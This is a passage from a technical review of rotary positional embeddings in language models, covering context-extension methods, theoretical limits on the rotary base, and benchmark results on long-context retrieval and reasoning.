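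Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation*, looked for the harmful pairs in Llama 3 8B, which has a training length of 8,192 tokens. They divided its pairs into eight groups by rotation speed. For one group at a time, they varied the largest distance the rotations could represent, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, while holding the other groups at half the training length, and measured needle retrieval.

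The fastest and slowest groups hardly affected accuracy, even when their distances went far beyond the training length. In the middle groups, accuracy collapsed as soon as distances exceeded that length. These results are still consistent with the explanation based on unfamiliar angles. With Llama 3's base of 500,000, the slowest pair turns only 0.32 radians over 131,072 tokens, which is new to the model but too small a turn to change a score much. Pair 40 turns about 2.2 radians in training and nearly six circles over 131,072 tokens. In a model with base 10,000, the slowest pairs turn much further, so they might reduce accuracy there.

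Lu and colleagues also tested how many pairs need changing. In each head, they ranked the 64 pairs by the product of their query and key lengths and compressed distances only in the highest-ranked ones. At 128,000 tokens, changing 32 pairs restored most of the model's accuracy, and changing 48 worked slightly better than changing all of them. When they started from the lowest-ranked pairs instead, accuracy did not recover until they had changed every pair. The formula for the score would suggest this result, because a pair with short vectors has little effect on the score at any angle.

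Their method compresses distances rather than frequencies. It keeps the true distance up to a window of w tokens, and replaces a larger distance m with

⌊(m − w)/sᵢ⌋ + w,

where the brackets mean rounding down and sᵢ is the compression for group i. Self-Extend uses a similar window for all pairs. This is another way to protect a previous-token head, because the rotation at distance 1 stays the same in every pair. In exchange, the model can no longer distinguish some neighbouring positions far from the query.

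### Attention in extended models

If stretching works by keeping rotation angles close to those seen in training, an extended model's attention weights should also resemble those it learned in training. Zhong and colleagues compared attention in versions of LLaMA 2 7B at 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. With unmodified RoPE, the distribution of attention over positions fluctuated at the longer length. With position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling or YaRN, it resembled the distribution at 2,000 tokens.

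They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' attention weights.

| Comparison | Unmodified RoPE | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With LLaMA 2 at 2,048 tokens | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| With Llama 3 at 8,192 tokens | 2.57 | 2.29 | 1.68 | 1.72 |

Several values are above 1, the usual maximum, so Zhong and colleagues must have scaled or summed them, and only the comparisons between methods are informative. Position interpolation changed attention on short inputs considerably, while the methods that avoid slowing fast pairs hardly changed it. The second row is weaker evidence, because Llama 3 differs from LLaMA 2 in much more than its training length. Attention patterns may also stay familiar for more than one reason. Slowing the rotations should help preserve the attention sink, according to *Frayed RoPE*, and Dong and colleagues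 found that slowing them also stretches the positional vectors in the hidden states.

The extended models still missed some needles despite their familiar attention patterns, often at the lengths and depths where attention had the highest entropy. Diffuse attention may cause these errors, but a model that can't find the needle for some other reason would probably also spread its attention more widely.

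Training on longer inputs reduced both problems. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned two models with NTK-aware scaling on the same number of tokens, one with sequences of 4,000 tokens and the other with sequences of 32,000. The model trained on longer sequences had clearly lower entropy and found many more needles. At about 64,000 tokens its entropy was generally below 5, which is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over fewer than 150 tokens if they used natural logarithms. The other model's entropy hardly changed during fine-tuning. Familiar angles are therefore not enough, and a model also seems to need practice choosing among so many tokens.

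### When stretching suits the text

Wu and colleagues ask what a longer text would have to be like for interpolation to keep each pair useful. Interpolation multiplies a pair's field and its resolution by α. With α = 4 and base 10,000, the slowest pair's field grows from about 27,200 to 109,000 tokens. But the distance at which the fastest pair's cosine has dropped by 0.1 grows from 0.45 to 1.8 tokens, so by this measure no pair can separate neighbouring tokens any more.

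Their condition is self-similarity. A task is self-similar if the distances that matter in a longer input are the same as those in a shorter one, each multiplied by α. A relevant token at distance r moves to αr, and since

(ω/α)(αr) = ωr,

the slowed pair turns through the same angle as before. The average contrast between relevant distances and distance 0 stays the same, and a frequency that matched the dependencies in training matches the longer ones after slowing.

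To test whether language is self-similar, Wu and colleagues measured the mutual information between tokens at different distances, which is how much knowing one token helps predict the other. They repeated the measurement on the same documents using tokenisers with different vocabulary sizes. A larger vocabulary divides a text into fewer, longer tokens, so a distance of one token covers more text. The curves of mutual information against distance remained similar.

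This evidence is indirect, because re-tokenising a document doesn't make it longer. It doesn't directly show whether a book's dependencies are stretched versions of an article's. Some may be, such as references to earlier chapters, but an adjective stands next to its noun in both. Language therefore can't be fully self-similar at short distances, which is another reason to stretch the slow pairs and leave the fast ones unchanged.

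Wu and colleagues also tested a task that is clearly not self-similar. They gave Llama 2 7B long lists of unrelated arithmetic problems, with numbers of one to five digits. A longer list has more problems, but the distances within each problem stay the same. The table shows perplexity by position in the list.

| Rotation | 0–2,047 | 2,048–4,095 | 4,096–8,191 | 8,192–16,383 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
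| Unmodified | 2.09 | 2.05 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Interpolated by 2 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 4.39 | – |
| Interpolated by 4 | 18.37 | 16.54 | 15.80 | 15.38 |

Interpolation prevented the collapse but made the model much worse at every position within its training length. With α = 4, perplexity on the answer tokens was about 16, worse than the 10 expected from guessing digits at random. Accuracy on exact answers stayed low, even where interpolation improved perplexity.

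Wu and colleagues contrast these figures with Chen and colleagues' results on books, where perplexity hardly changed. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned their models for 1,000 steps, while Wu and colleagues describe no fine-tuning for the arithmetic test. Before fine-tuning, interpolation by 4 more than doubled LLaMA 7B's perplexity on books, from 7.2 to 16.1, while it multiplied Llama 2's perplexity on arithmetic by more than seven. The increase was still larger on arithmetic, as the theory predicts, but these results don't show how much of it fine-tuning could reverse.

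### What each method gives up

Position interpolation reduces precision about nearby positions, and fine-tuning does not fully restore it. Peng and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B's context window sixteenfold with each method, fine-tuned the model for 400 steps and tested it on short tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
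| Original model | 51.0 | 77.8 | 35.7 | 34.3 |
| Position interpolation | 44.8 | 70.2 | 25.9 | 34.1 |
| NTK-aware | 47.4 | 73.9 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| By parts | 48.5 | 76.6 | 32.7 | 33.4 |
| YaRN | 48.1 | 77.2 | 30.0 | 35.1 |

MMLU questions have four options, so the interpolated model did little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues found the largest loss on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where accuracy fell from 76.1% to 64.7% after a sixteenfold extension. They suggest that BoolQ requires close attention to word order, which is consistent with the previous-token example.

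NTK-aware scaling keeps nearby positions more distinct but no longer keeps every pair within its trained range. Scaling by parts keeps the partial-cycle pairs in range, but it adds two thresholds that may need tuning for each family of models. YaRN's temperature changes attention in every head, including heads whose attention was not too diffuse. In the table, adding the temperature lowered the MMLU score by 2.7 points but raised two of the other scores, so its effect on short tasks is unclear.

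Recent tests measured how well these methods work without fine-tuning. *Frayed RoPE* reports RULER scores for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000-token inputs. At 16,000 tokens, the unmodified model scored almost zero, while with YaRN it scored 40.1, not far below the 46.2 it scored unmodified at 4,000 tokens. Lu and colleagues tested larger extensions, and the table gives their average RULER scores at 128,000 tokens.

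| Method | Llama 3 8B (from 8,000) | Mistral 7B v0.2 (from 32,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Dynamic NTK | 16.7 | 56.4 |
| YaRN | 9.7 | 62.4 |
| Self-Extend | 48.5 | 65.0 |
| Dimension-wise | 56.1 | 67.1 |

At a fourfold extension, changing the frequencies works nearly as well as compressing distant positions. At sixteenfold, it works much worse, even though Lu and colleagues searched for the best base for both frequency methods. Their own method has an advantage in this comparison because they chose its distances by testing needle retrieval, and much of RULER consists of similar tasks. On variable tracking with Llama 3, their method scored 49.6, while ReRoPE, a simpler method that caps all distances, scored 78.6.

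A model with a fixed α also uses slowed rotations on short inputs that don't need them. Dynamic scaling avoids this by keeping α at 1 up to the training length, then setting it to the current length divided by the training length. But α then changes with every token the model generates beyond the training length, and so does the rotation of every earlier key. The model therefore has to store keys unrotated and rotate them all again at each step.

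## Does rotation itself limit how long a context can be?

Slowing the rotations keeps a long input within the angles seen in training, and training on long sequences exposes the model to every angle. Several papers argue that context length would still be limited, because rotation makes it harder for an attention head to tell a matching token from others, or one position from another, as distances grow. Most of their proofs concern a single head with fixed query and key vectors, so the strength of their argument depends on how much those proofs imply about a whole trained model.

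### A minimum base for each length

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, start from a simple requirement: a token that resembles the query should score higher than a random one. They treat the query's coordinates as independent random numbers with the same standard deviation σ. They draw a random key in the same way, and make a similar key by adding noise that averages zero to the query. The similar key's expected advantage at distance m is then

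2σ² Σⱼ cos(ωⱼm).

The noise averages out, leaving the dot product of the query with a rotated copy of itself, to which each rotary pair contributes one cosine. The sum of these cosines is the same one that makes scores decay for fully aligned vectors. In a head of width 128, the sum starts at 64 and falls as the cosines go out of phase with increasing distance. Where the sum is negative, a similar token scores lower on average than a random one.

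On this view, a base supports contexts up to the longest distance over which the sum never drops below zero. Men and colleagues searched numerically for the smallest base that meets this condition for a given context length.

| Context length (tokens) | Smallest base |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27,000 |
| 8,000 | 84,000 |
| 32,000 | 640,000 |
| 128,000 | 7.8 million |
| 1 million | 510 million |

Llama 3 8B's base of 500,000 is well above the bound for its training length of 8,192 tokens, but LLaMA 2's base of 10,000 is below the bound for 4,096. Yet LLaMA 2 handles that length well enough that Hsieh and colleagues used its score at 4,000 tokens as the pass mark in RULER. One reason may be that the condition is strict, since a dip below zero at a single distance counts as failure. Averaged over neighbouring distances, the sum for base 10,000 stays positive until nearly 6,000 tokens. Men and colleagues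 also acknowledge that stacked layers can carry information further than one head can reach, which loosens the bound.

The assumption that every coordinate varies equally matters more. In the general form of the proof, the variance of each pair's coordinates multiplies its cosine, so a head whose content varies mainly in slow pairs keeps its advantage over longer distances. If all the variation is in the slowest pair, even a base of 10,000 supports about 13,600 tokens, the distance at which that pair has made a quarter turn. Trained retrieval heads depend on slow pairs, and Bayram found that the function of these heads depends on how fast the pairs rotate rather than on the base itself.

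### Low perplexity without retrieval

The experiments support a looser version of the bound. Men and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 32,000-token sequences with a range of bases, then tested it on Long-eval, where the model must report the number on one named line among many similar ones. Perplexity hardly differed between the bases, but retrieval became much less accurate when the base was below roughly the predicted minimum. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very poor retrieval. Baichuan2 7B, which also had an original base of 10,000, behaved similarly.

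Perplexity was most misleading for very small bases. Liu and colleagues found that with a base of 500, perplexity stayed smooth beyond 48,000 tokens. When Men and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 with this base, perplexity was still low at 128,000 tokens, but the model could not retrieve information from inputs as short as 1,000 tokens. They call this a superficial long-context ability. At this base, the sum of cosines is negative on average from about 300 to 1,600 tokens, so attending that far back helps little. The model learns to rely on nearby text, so its perplexity hardly depends on the length of the input.

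Unfamiliar angles can't explain this kind of failure. Men and colleagues also extended LLaMA 2 to 32,000 tokens in two ways, neither of which produced angles outside the trained range. One raised the base to 5 million. The other slowed pairs 44 to 63 by a factor of 8 and gave the faster pairs a base of about 206,000. After training on 32,000-token inputs, the first model scored 27% on Long-eval at 30,000 tokens and the second scored zero. Up to that distance, the sum of cosines is never negative in the first model but is negative at 2,554 distances in the second. Counting the pairs that stay within a quarter turn over 30,000 tokens is simpler and gives the same ranking, with 23 in the first model and nine in the second.

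The base also matters when a model trains with it from the start. Men and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 4,096-token sequences with a base of 100, and it could retrieve only from about the last 500 tokens. The formula is rough, though. With a base of 100, the sum first turns negative at about 60 tokens, but the model could retrieve from about eight times as far back. Fine-tuning it on longer inputs with a base of 10,000 extended its reach, and a base of 1 million extended it further. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with a base of 10,000 reached almost the same distance as the smaller one, so a larger model did not make up for a small base.

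### Fast waves as noise

Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that, as the context grows, a rotary head loses its tendency to score nearby tokens higher and to rank tokens consistently across positions. In a position inversion, a key scores higher at a distant position than at a much nearer one. In a token inversion, a key that outscores another key at one position scores lower than that key at a different position. The probability of each inversion approaches 0.5, which is no better than guessing. They also prove that aliasing can occur, meaning that the score stays the same when a key moves to another position or when a different token replaces it.

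In the argument for inversion, the query and key are fixed and the distance between them is random. A pair of dimensions that completes many turns within the context is about equally likely to be at any angle, so its contribution averages zero, with a variance of half its squared amplitude. Because the pairs turn at different speeds, their contributions are nearly independent and their variances add. The sum of many such contributions is approximately Gaussian. Fifty pairs, each with an amplitude of 1, produce noise with a standard deviation of 5.

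The difference between two keys' scores is also a sum of waves at the same frequencies, so the same reasoning applies to it. Suppose one key scores 1 higher than another in each of a head's 64 dimension pairs before rotation. The pairs that barely rotate preserve their part of that difference, and the others turn theirs into noise.

| Pairs that hardly turn | Steady lead | Standard deviation of the noise | Distances at which the order reverses |
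|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 5.0 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 8 | 5.3 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 23% |
| 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 50% |

A longer context moves the head down this table because more pairs have room to turn, while a larger base moves it back up by slowing their rotation. Du and colleagues prove that increasing the base helps the head distinguish tokens but makes positions harder to distinguish, and that no base preserves both abilities.

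Raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 reduces precision about neighbouring tokens only slightly. In a head with equal amplitudes, the typical change in score when a key moves by one token falls by only about 14%, because the fastest pair keeps its speed. But over 8,192 tokens, the same increase leaves many more pairs within a quarter turn, which makes content matching much more stable.

### How well the noise argument fits trained heads

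The chance of an inversion in a head reaches its limit of 0.5 only when the head's slowest pair has also turned many times. In Llama 3, that pair takes about 2.56 million tokens to turn once. At shorter lengths, the chance depends on how the head divides its amplitude among the pairs.

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, by Wu and colleagues, shares two authors with the inversion proofs. It points out that the earlier Gaussian approximation assumes fairly regular amplitudes with no dominant pair. This assumption can fail badly, as the paper's measurements of queries and keys from the first layer of Qwen3 8B show. When the paper calculated how much each pair contributed to the difference between two keys, one slow pair held 92% of the total squared amplitude. That pair turns only 0.54 radians over 32,768 tokens, so it does not behave like noise, and treating it as noise gave a predicted variance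 more than 11 times the measured one. If this pair carried a key's whole lead and began perfectly aligned, the lead would last for about 95,000 tokens.

The 92% is a total over all heads in the layer, so a few heads with very long vectors could account for most of it. Still, it agrees with the concentration in slow pairs that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma and Llama. Trained heads should therefore avoid token inversion up to much longer contexts than a head with equal amplitudes would.

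The result about position also leaves some useful behaviour intact. Wu and colleagues prove a version that compares a key M + 1 to 2M tokens back with the same key 2M + 1 to 3M tokens back. They note that fixed-distance patterns can survive, so a head with no preference between those two ranges can still reliably pick out the previous token. Aliasing isn't always harmful either, because a head that searches for a name should give it the same score wherever it appears, as a NoPE head does.

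Wu and colleagues note that their proof of the limit requires the noise to become exactly Gaussian. This is impossible in a head of fixed width, because its scores have a maximum and a Gaussian has none. But the limit of 0.5 for token inversion can hold without this assumption. With a base of 500,000, the frequencies have no whole-number relations to one another or to a full circle, so over an unlimited distance the pairs pass through every combination of angles equally often. Adding half a turn to every angle changes a lead into an equal deficit, so leads and deficits must be equally common. The limit holds for such a head, but it describes inputs many times longer than the slowest pair's period.

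### Can several heads and layers compensate?

A proof about one head doesn't show that a complete model will fail, because two tokens with the same score in one head will usually have different scores in another, and a later layer can combine the outputs of several heads. Du and colleagues address this objection with experiments on complete models and conclude that many heads and layers are not enough to overcome the limitations.

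A comment posted with *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, written in the authors' voice, describes the main test, in which the model reads a list and has to name the k-th item. According to the comment, models optimised for needle retrieval inevitably struggle with this simple task. The theory predicts this, because slowing the rotations to protect content matching should weaken the model's ability to tell positions apart.

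The test is good evidence that current models have trouble with positions, but weaker evidence that rotation is the cause. If the items differ in length, the k-th item is not at a fixed token position, so the model has to count items as well as locate tokens. That might be equally hard with a different positional encoding. Urrutia and colleagues' small models, using a single rotary pair, could return the symbol at a requested position among 32 tokens, so rotation can support indexing over short inputs. To show that rotation causes the failure over long inputs, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different encodings, or at least different bases, and compare them on the same lists.

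The comment also offers practical advice that does not depend on the cause. It suggests treating advertised context windows with caution and using systems of agents that divide a long input into shorter ones.

### Two demands on one score difference

Wu and colleagues replace the assumption about amplitudes with a more general theorem. Let D(m) be one key's lead over another at distance m, and suppose the lead is positive at distance 0. A semantic reversal is any distance at which D(m) is negative. The reversal probability is the fraction of distances in a context of M tokens that are reversals.

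Positional insensitivity is the opposite problem, in which moving a key by one token hardly changes its score. To compare heads with different vector lengths, they divide the change by the combined size of the amplitudes:

g(m) = |S(m + 1) − S(m)| / U, with U = √(Σⱼ Aⱼ²).

The head is insensitive at distance m if g(m) is below a chosen threshold ζ. The theorem applies both measures to the lead D, so there S = D and the amplitudes are those of D.

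Both failures depend on the high-frequency norm share,

r = √(Σ Aⱼ² over the fast pairs) / U.

For example, if a head has one fast pair with an amplitude of 3 and one slow pair with an amplitude of 4, its share is 3/5, or 0.6. Which pairs count as fast depends on the context length. For Qwen3 8B, the cutoff that Wu and colleagues use in practice is about one full circle over the context, which makes 40 of the 64 pairs fast at 32,768 tokens.

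For the fast pairs, the score provably averages close to zero, with a variance close to half the total squared amplitude. The proof gives explicit limits on the error and holds for any fixed amplitudes and phases, however unequal. It does not show that the scores follow a Gaussian curve, which is a separate assumption checked by averaging the score distributions of many query-key combinations in Qwen3 8B.

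The two failures push the norm share in opposite directions. In a longer context, the pairs that still count as slow are slower than before and change less from one token to the next. To stay sensitive to a one-token move, the lead must therefore have a minimum norm share, and that minimum rises with M. But more amplitude in fast pairs also means more noise in the lead, which raises a lower bound on how often it reverses. For a tolerated reversal probability δ, the theorem concludes that there is a length M_max such that

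M > M_max implies that the reversal probability exceeds δ or g(m) is below ζ at every distance.

The conditions are that every pair rotates, the vectors stay the same at all lengths, and the distribution of D(m) is close enough to Gaussian. The tolerance δ must also lie in a range where the bound can detect a crossing.

The proof gives little reason to think that current models have reached M_max. Wu and colleagues describe the bound as deliberately conservative, and the proof's constants make it extremely conservative for Qwen3 8B's frequencies. Unless the required sensitivity is more than about four-fifths of the theoretical maximum, the theorem can rule out only lengths above roughly 100 million tokens. Wu and colleagues also use a much smaller constant, chosen to match measured scores, which would lower this figure to about 5 million. The proof therefore shows that a limit exists under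 its conditions, without showing that the limit explains failures at 100,000 tokens.

The trade-off can still matter at shorter lengths. In the first layers of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the norm share almost completely determined which query-key combinations responded most to a one-token move, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Wu and colleagues built a tool, RoPE Profiler, to measure both weaknesses in running models.

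Even a much tighter bound would apply only to one score difference in one head, and a model can use separate heads for picking out exact positions and for matching content. In induction, for example, a previous-token head picks out the exact position and a later head matches by content, so neither head needs both abilities at long range.

### Rounding errors

A very large base protects content matching, but *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (Liu, 2026) derives an upper bound on the base from the limited precision with which computers store numbers. If a pair turns too slowly, the change from one token to the next is too small for the computer to represent, so the pair no longer encodes that change. Liu argues that the lower and upper bounds leave only a limited range of usable bases, and that attempts to go beyond 1 million tokens meet a limit that no architecture or training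 can remove.

Liu's simplest lower bound requires the slowest pair not to complete a full circle within the context of L tokens:

base > L/2π.

For 128,000 tokens this gives a base of about 21,000, more than 370 times smaller than the minimum that Men and colleagues calculate. Liu's bound is lower because it only prevents the slowest pair from repeating, while theirs requires similar tokens to keep an advantage at every distance. Liu also argues that deeper models need larger bases because misalignment builds up from layer to layer. This is doubtful, because heads do not pass a token's angle on to the next layer.

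The effect of rounding depends on which numbers a program rounds. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can't represent every whole number above 256. Between 1,024 and 2,048 it represents only every eighth one, so a program that stored positions this way would give many neighbouring tokens the same rotation. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding error in the angle of Llama 3's second-fastest pair is at most about 0.03 radians at position 1 million. That is too small to make neighbours indistinguishable, since the pair turns 0.81 radians per token. Rounding does stop the slowest pairs from distinguishing single tokens, but those pairs would contribute almost nothing to separating neighbours even with perfect arithmetic. LongRoPE extends the context beyond 2 million tokens, which also suggests that there is no hard limit at 1 million.

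Rounding also affects the rotated vectors. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that bfloat16 compromises the relative positions that RoPE encodes. Rounding errors depend on the absolute angles, so shifting every token by the same number of positions can change the attention scores.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested how much rounding matters by adding shifts of 16 to 1,024 to position numbers within the trained context. It used 21 models with either RoPE or ALiBi, an encoding that lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, the shifts changed only 40 of the models' 948,000 answers. In bfloat16, all but one of the RoPE models stayed within 2.2 percentage points of their original accuracy. Rounding evidently does little harm at these lengths, but the test does not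 show what happens at hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### What rotation lets a model compute at any length

Another way to look for a limit is to ask which tasks a transformer can perform correctly on inputs of every length. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) studies this for transformers with fixed numerical precision, using sets of strings defined by simple rules. Without positional encoding, such a model can express any combination of rules about whether some symbol occurred earlier. For example, it can check that a string starts with "a", but not that its length is even.

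Rotation can give a model the ability to check whether a sequence has even length if every pair returns to exactly the same angle after a whole number of tokens. For example, a pair that makes half a turn per token has one angle at even positions and another at odd ones. Jerad and colleagues prove that these periodic rotations add only rules about the remainder when a position is divided by a fixed number.

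Standard RoPE doesn't have this property, because its angles never repeat exactly. It adds a way to look back a fixed number of tokens, as a previous-token head does. This works only while the target's score exceeds every other score by a margin that depends on the numerical precision. Over long distances, the waves nearly realign at other positions, as they do at distance 45 in the worked example. This narrows the gap between the target's score and the next highest, so the method is guaranteed to work only up to some length.

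Experiments with small trained models mostly followed the theory. Periodic rotations generalised to longer strings on the rules that involve remainders, while standard RoPE failed on the even-length rule and on repetitions of "ab" with every base tested. When strings had to end with "a", so that the model only needed to look at the last symbol, six of the seven RoPE bases stayed perfect up to longer lengths than models with no positional encoding. When strings had to start with "a" or contain "ab" anywhere, all seven did worse than models with no positional encoding.

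Finding "ab" anywhere in a string requires both a local check and a search over all of it. Jerad and colleagues suggest that rotation's bias towards nearby tokens interferes with the search. Slow pairs and specialised heads may reduce this interference in large models, but these results show that changing the base does not remove the interference in small models.

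## How much of long-context failure comes from the rotary encoding?

Models often handle a long input badly even when it fits their advertised window. The rotary encoding causes part of this failure, since changing only the distances used to rotate queries and keys can raise or lower accuracy by tens of points. But no experiment has measured its overall share. A longer input also gives each attention head more tokens to choose from, and most studies change distance and the number of tokens together.

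### The gap inside the advertised window

Wu and colleagues, who proved the trade-off between stable preferences and sensitivity to position, tested Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks from nine sets of benchmarks. In BABILong, for example, the model must use simple facts hidden in a long text to work out where a person is or how many objects they are holding. LongReason mixes reading, logic and mathematics. In NoLiMa, the question is worded differently from the fact it concerns, so the model can find the fact only through an association. The table gives the unmodified models' accuracy in per cent.

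| Task | Qwen3, 8,000 tokens | Qwen3, 16,000 | Llama 3.1, 8,000 | Llama 3.1, 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong, average of nine tasks | 57.3 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 48.4 |
| LongReason | 84 | 72 | 76 | 64 |
| NoLiMa, one association | 4 | 12 | 36 | 24 |

Doubling the input lowered the BABILong average by 12 points in Qwen and 7 in Llama, although Llama's window is 128,000 tokens. The averages cover 225 questions per length, but each of the other rows covers only 25, so one answer changes a row's score by 4 points. Accuracy can also fall at much shorter lengths. On a task that requires chaining relations, Qwen's accuracy fell from 96% with about 500 tokens of context to 76% with 3,000.

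The difficulty of the task matters as well as the length of the context. In a newer version of RULER, with about 8,000 tokens, Qwen retrieved items by their keys 99% of the time in the basic variant but only 64% of the time in the hardest one. The hardest variant also requires the model to answer an exam question that it retrieves. Both models are small, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

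### Re-scoring tokens at other distances

Wu and colleagues used their diagnostic tool, RoPE Profiler, to find out which weakness of rotation affects which tasks. While a model answers ordinary benchmark questions, the tool records the model's queries and keys before rotation, sampling up to four queries from each question and up to 16 keys from the context. It then keeps these vectors fixed and calculates the scores they would have at every distance from zero to the length of the input. This requires only the score formula, so the model doesn't have to run again.

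The tool measures semantic reversal by comparing two keys for the same query. It takes the key that scores higher at distance 0 and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its lead over all distances. The estimated probability of a reversal is

Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean lead equals its standard deviation, for example, the order reverses at about 16% of distances. The semantic score is 1 minus the average of these probabilities. The positional score is the average of g(m), the normalised change in a key's score when it moves by one token.

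The two scores have different scales, so Wu and colleagues rank all 49 task settings on each one, with rank 1 the best. If a setting has semantic rank r_S and positional rank r_P, its relative susceptibility to semantic reversal is

w = 1/2 + (r_S − r_P)/96.

A setting that ranks 40th for semantic stability and 10th for positional sensitivity has a value of 0.81. The measure is relative, so a high value doesn't mean that reversals are frequent or that they cause the model's errors.

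Reasoning tasks mostly leaned towards semantic reversal, and retrieval with multiple keys leaned towards positional insensitivity. The settings ranked similarly in Qwen and Llama, with a rank correlation of 0.658. The main exception was a task in which the model must give the item immediately before or after a given one in a list. Its three settings were the most susceptible to semantic reversal in Qwen but ranked between 34th and 38th in Llama.

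Wu and colleagues interpret the agreement as evidence that the tool measures something intrinsic to the tasks, but input length probably explains part of it. The tool evaluates each setting over distances up to its own input length, and a longer range gives reversals more chances to occur. Among the 15 tasks that appear at exactly two lengths, the longer version leaned more towards semantic reversal in all 15 for Qwen and in 13 for Llama. Two models could therefore agree on the ranking partly because their inputs are similar in length.

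### What adjusting the fast pairs achieves

Based on this diagnosis, Wu and colleagues weakened the fast pairs or stopped their rotation for settings that lean towards semantic reversal. For the others, they strengthened the fast pairs. Without retraining the model, they first adjusted the 5% of heads whose share of amplitude in fast pairs varied most between settings. If no strength of adjustment helped, they tried again with 10% of heads.

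The best result beat the unmodified model in 31 of 49 settings for Qwen and 32 of 49 for Llama. The largest gains were 20 percentage points on counting objects (from one correct answer out of 25 to six) and 25 points on finding a neighbouring item (from none out of 12 to three).

These are the best results of a search, and Wu and colleagues chose them on the same examples they used to measure the gains. Such a search finds gains even if the changes do nothing useful. Suppose a useless change raises accuracy in a third of settings, lowers it in a third and has no effect in the rest. If three strengths acted independently, the best of them would show a gain in about 70% of settings. Wu and colleagues say that anyone choosing a strength for practical use would need to test it on new examples.

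This problem has less effect on results when a single strength is applied to every setting in a group. In Llama, stopping the rotation of the fast pairs in the first set of heads raised average accuracy by 2.4 points over the 23 settings that leaned towards semantic reversal. It raised accuracy in 14 of them and lowered it in four. In Qwen, removing the fast pairs' contribution raised the average by only 0.1 points, or by 2.9 points with the three neighbouring-item settings excluded. Strengthening the fast pairs lowered average accuracy in both models at every strength. At the highest strength, Llama's accuracy on retrieving conversation topics fell from 74% to zero.

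The neighbouring-item task is also a problem for the diagnosis. In Qwen, it was the task most susceptible to semantic reversal, yet the recommended remedy of removing the fast pairs' contribution reduced the number of correct answers from 11 to four out of 36. Losing the fast pairs would be expected to hurt, because finding an adjacent item requires precise position. A weakness measured before the softmax evidently does not reliably indicate what makes the final answer wrong.

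The consistent gains are therefore small compared with the gap between short and long inputs. Rotation could still account for a larger share of the failure than these gains, because the interventions changed only a few heads and the models had no chance to adapt.

### Distances that training rarely covers

In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute the shortfall to the training data rather than the rotation formula. A sequence of L tokens contains L − i pairs of tokens at distance i, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs at distance 1 but only one at distance 2,047. Even if every sequence fills the training length, only a quarter of the pairs are more than half that length apart, and about 6% are more than three-quarters of it apart.

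Short documents make the imbalance worse. In SlimPajama, a common training corpus, fewer than 20% of the token pairs within 2,048 tokens were at least 1,024 apart, and fewer than 5% were at least 1,536 apart. Training therefore includes relatively few examples of the longest distances.

An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other on 4,096. They hid four numbers in a text and defined a model's effective length as the longest input at which it could find at least two. The model trained on longer sequences reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. Each model had encountered a distance of 1,280 tokens about 100 billion times in training when its effective length reached that distance. This suggests that how often a model encounters a distance in training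 matters more than the nominal training length, though a comparison of two models can't rule out other explanations.

An and colleagues then changed the distances in trained models without changing their weights. Their method, STRING, keeps the true distance m for tokens in the nearest third of the training length. For tokens further away, it uses

m − S + W,

where S is a third of the training length and W is 128. With a training length of 128,000, a token 120,000 places back gets the rotation of one about 77,000 places back. This avoids the rarest distances, at the cost of giving some near and far tokens the same rotation. The table shows RULER scores at 128,000 tokens.

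| Model | Original distances | STRING |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 53.7 | 84.6 |

These gains are strong evidence that distances cause part of the failure. The text, the weights and the number of competing tokens all stayed the same, so dilution alone can't explain the improvement. The gains were uneven. In the 70B Llama, the score for tracking variables rose from 59 to 96, but in the 8B model, the score for aggregating information across the input rose only from 36.2 to 37.6.

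It is less clear that long distances are difficult because they are rare in training. STRING also makes distant tokens rotate less relative to the query, which would help if large rotations interfered with content matching for a reason other than rarity. An and colleagues also tried YaRN, Self-Extend and ReRoPE, set to fit the whole input into two-thirds of the training length. These methods also reduce the use of rare distances, but none improved the RULER score of Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison shows that avoiding rare distances isn't sufficient, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because these methods alter attention in other ways that may have cancelled the benefit.

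### Failure when retrieval is perfect

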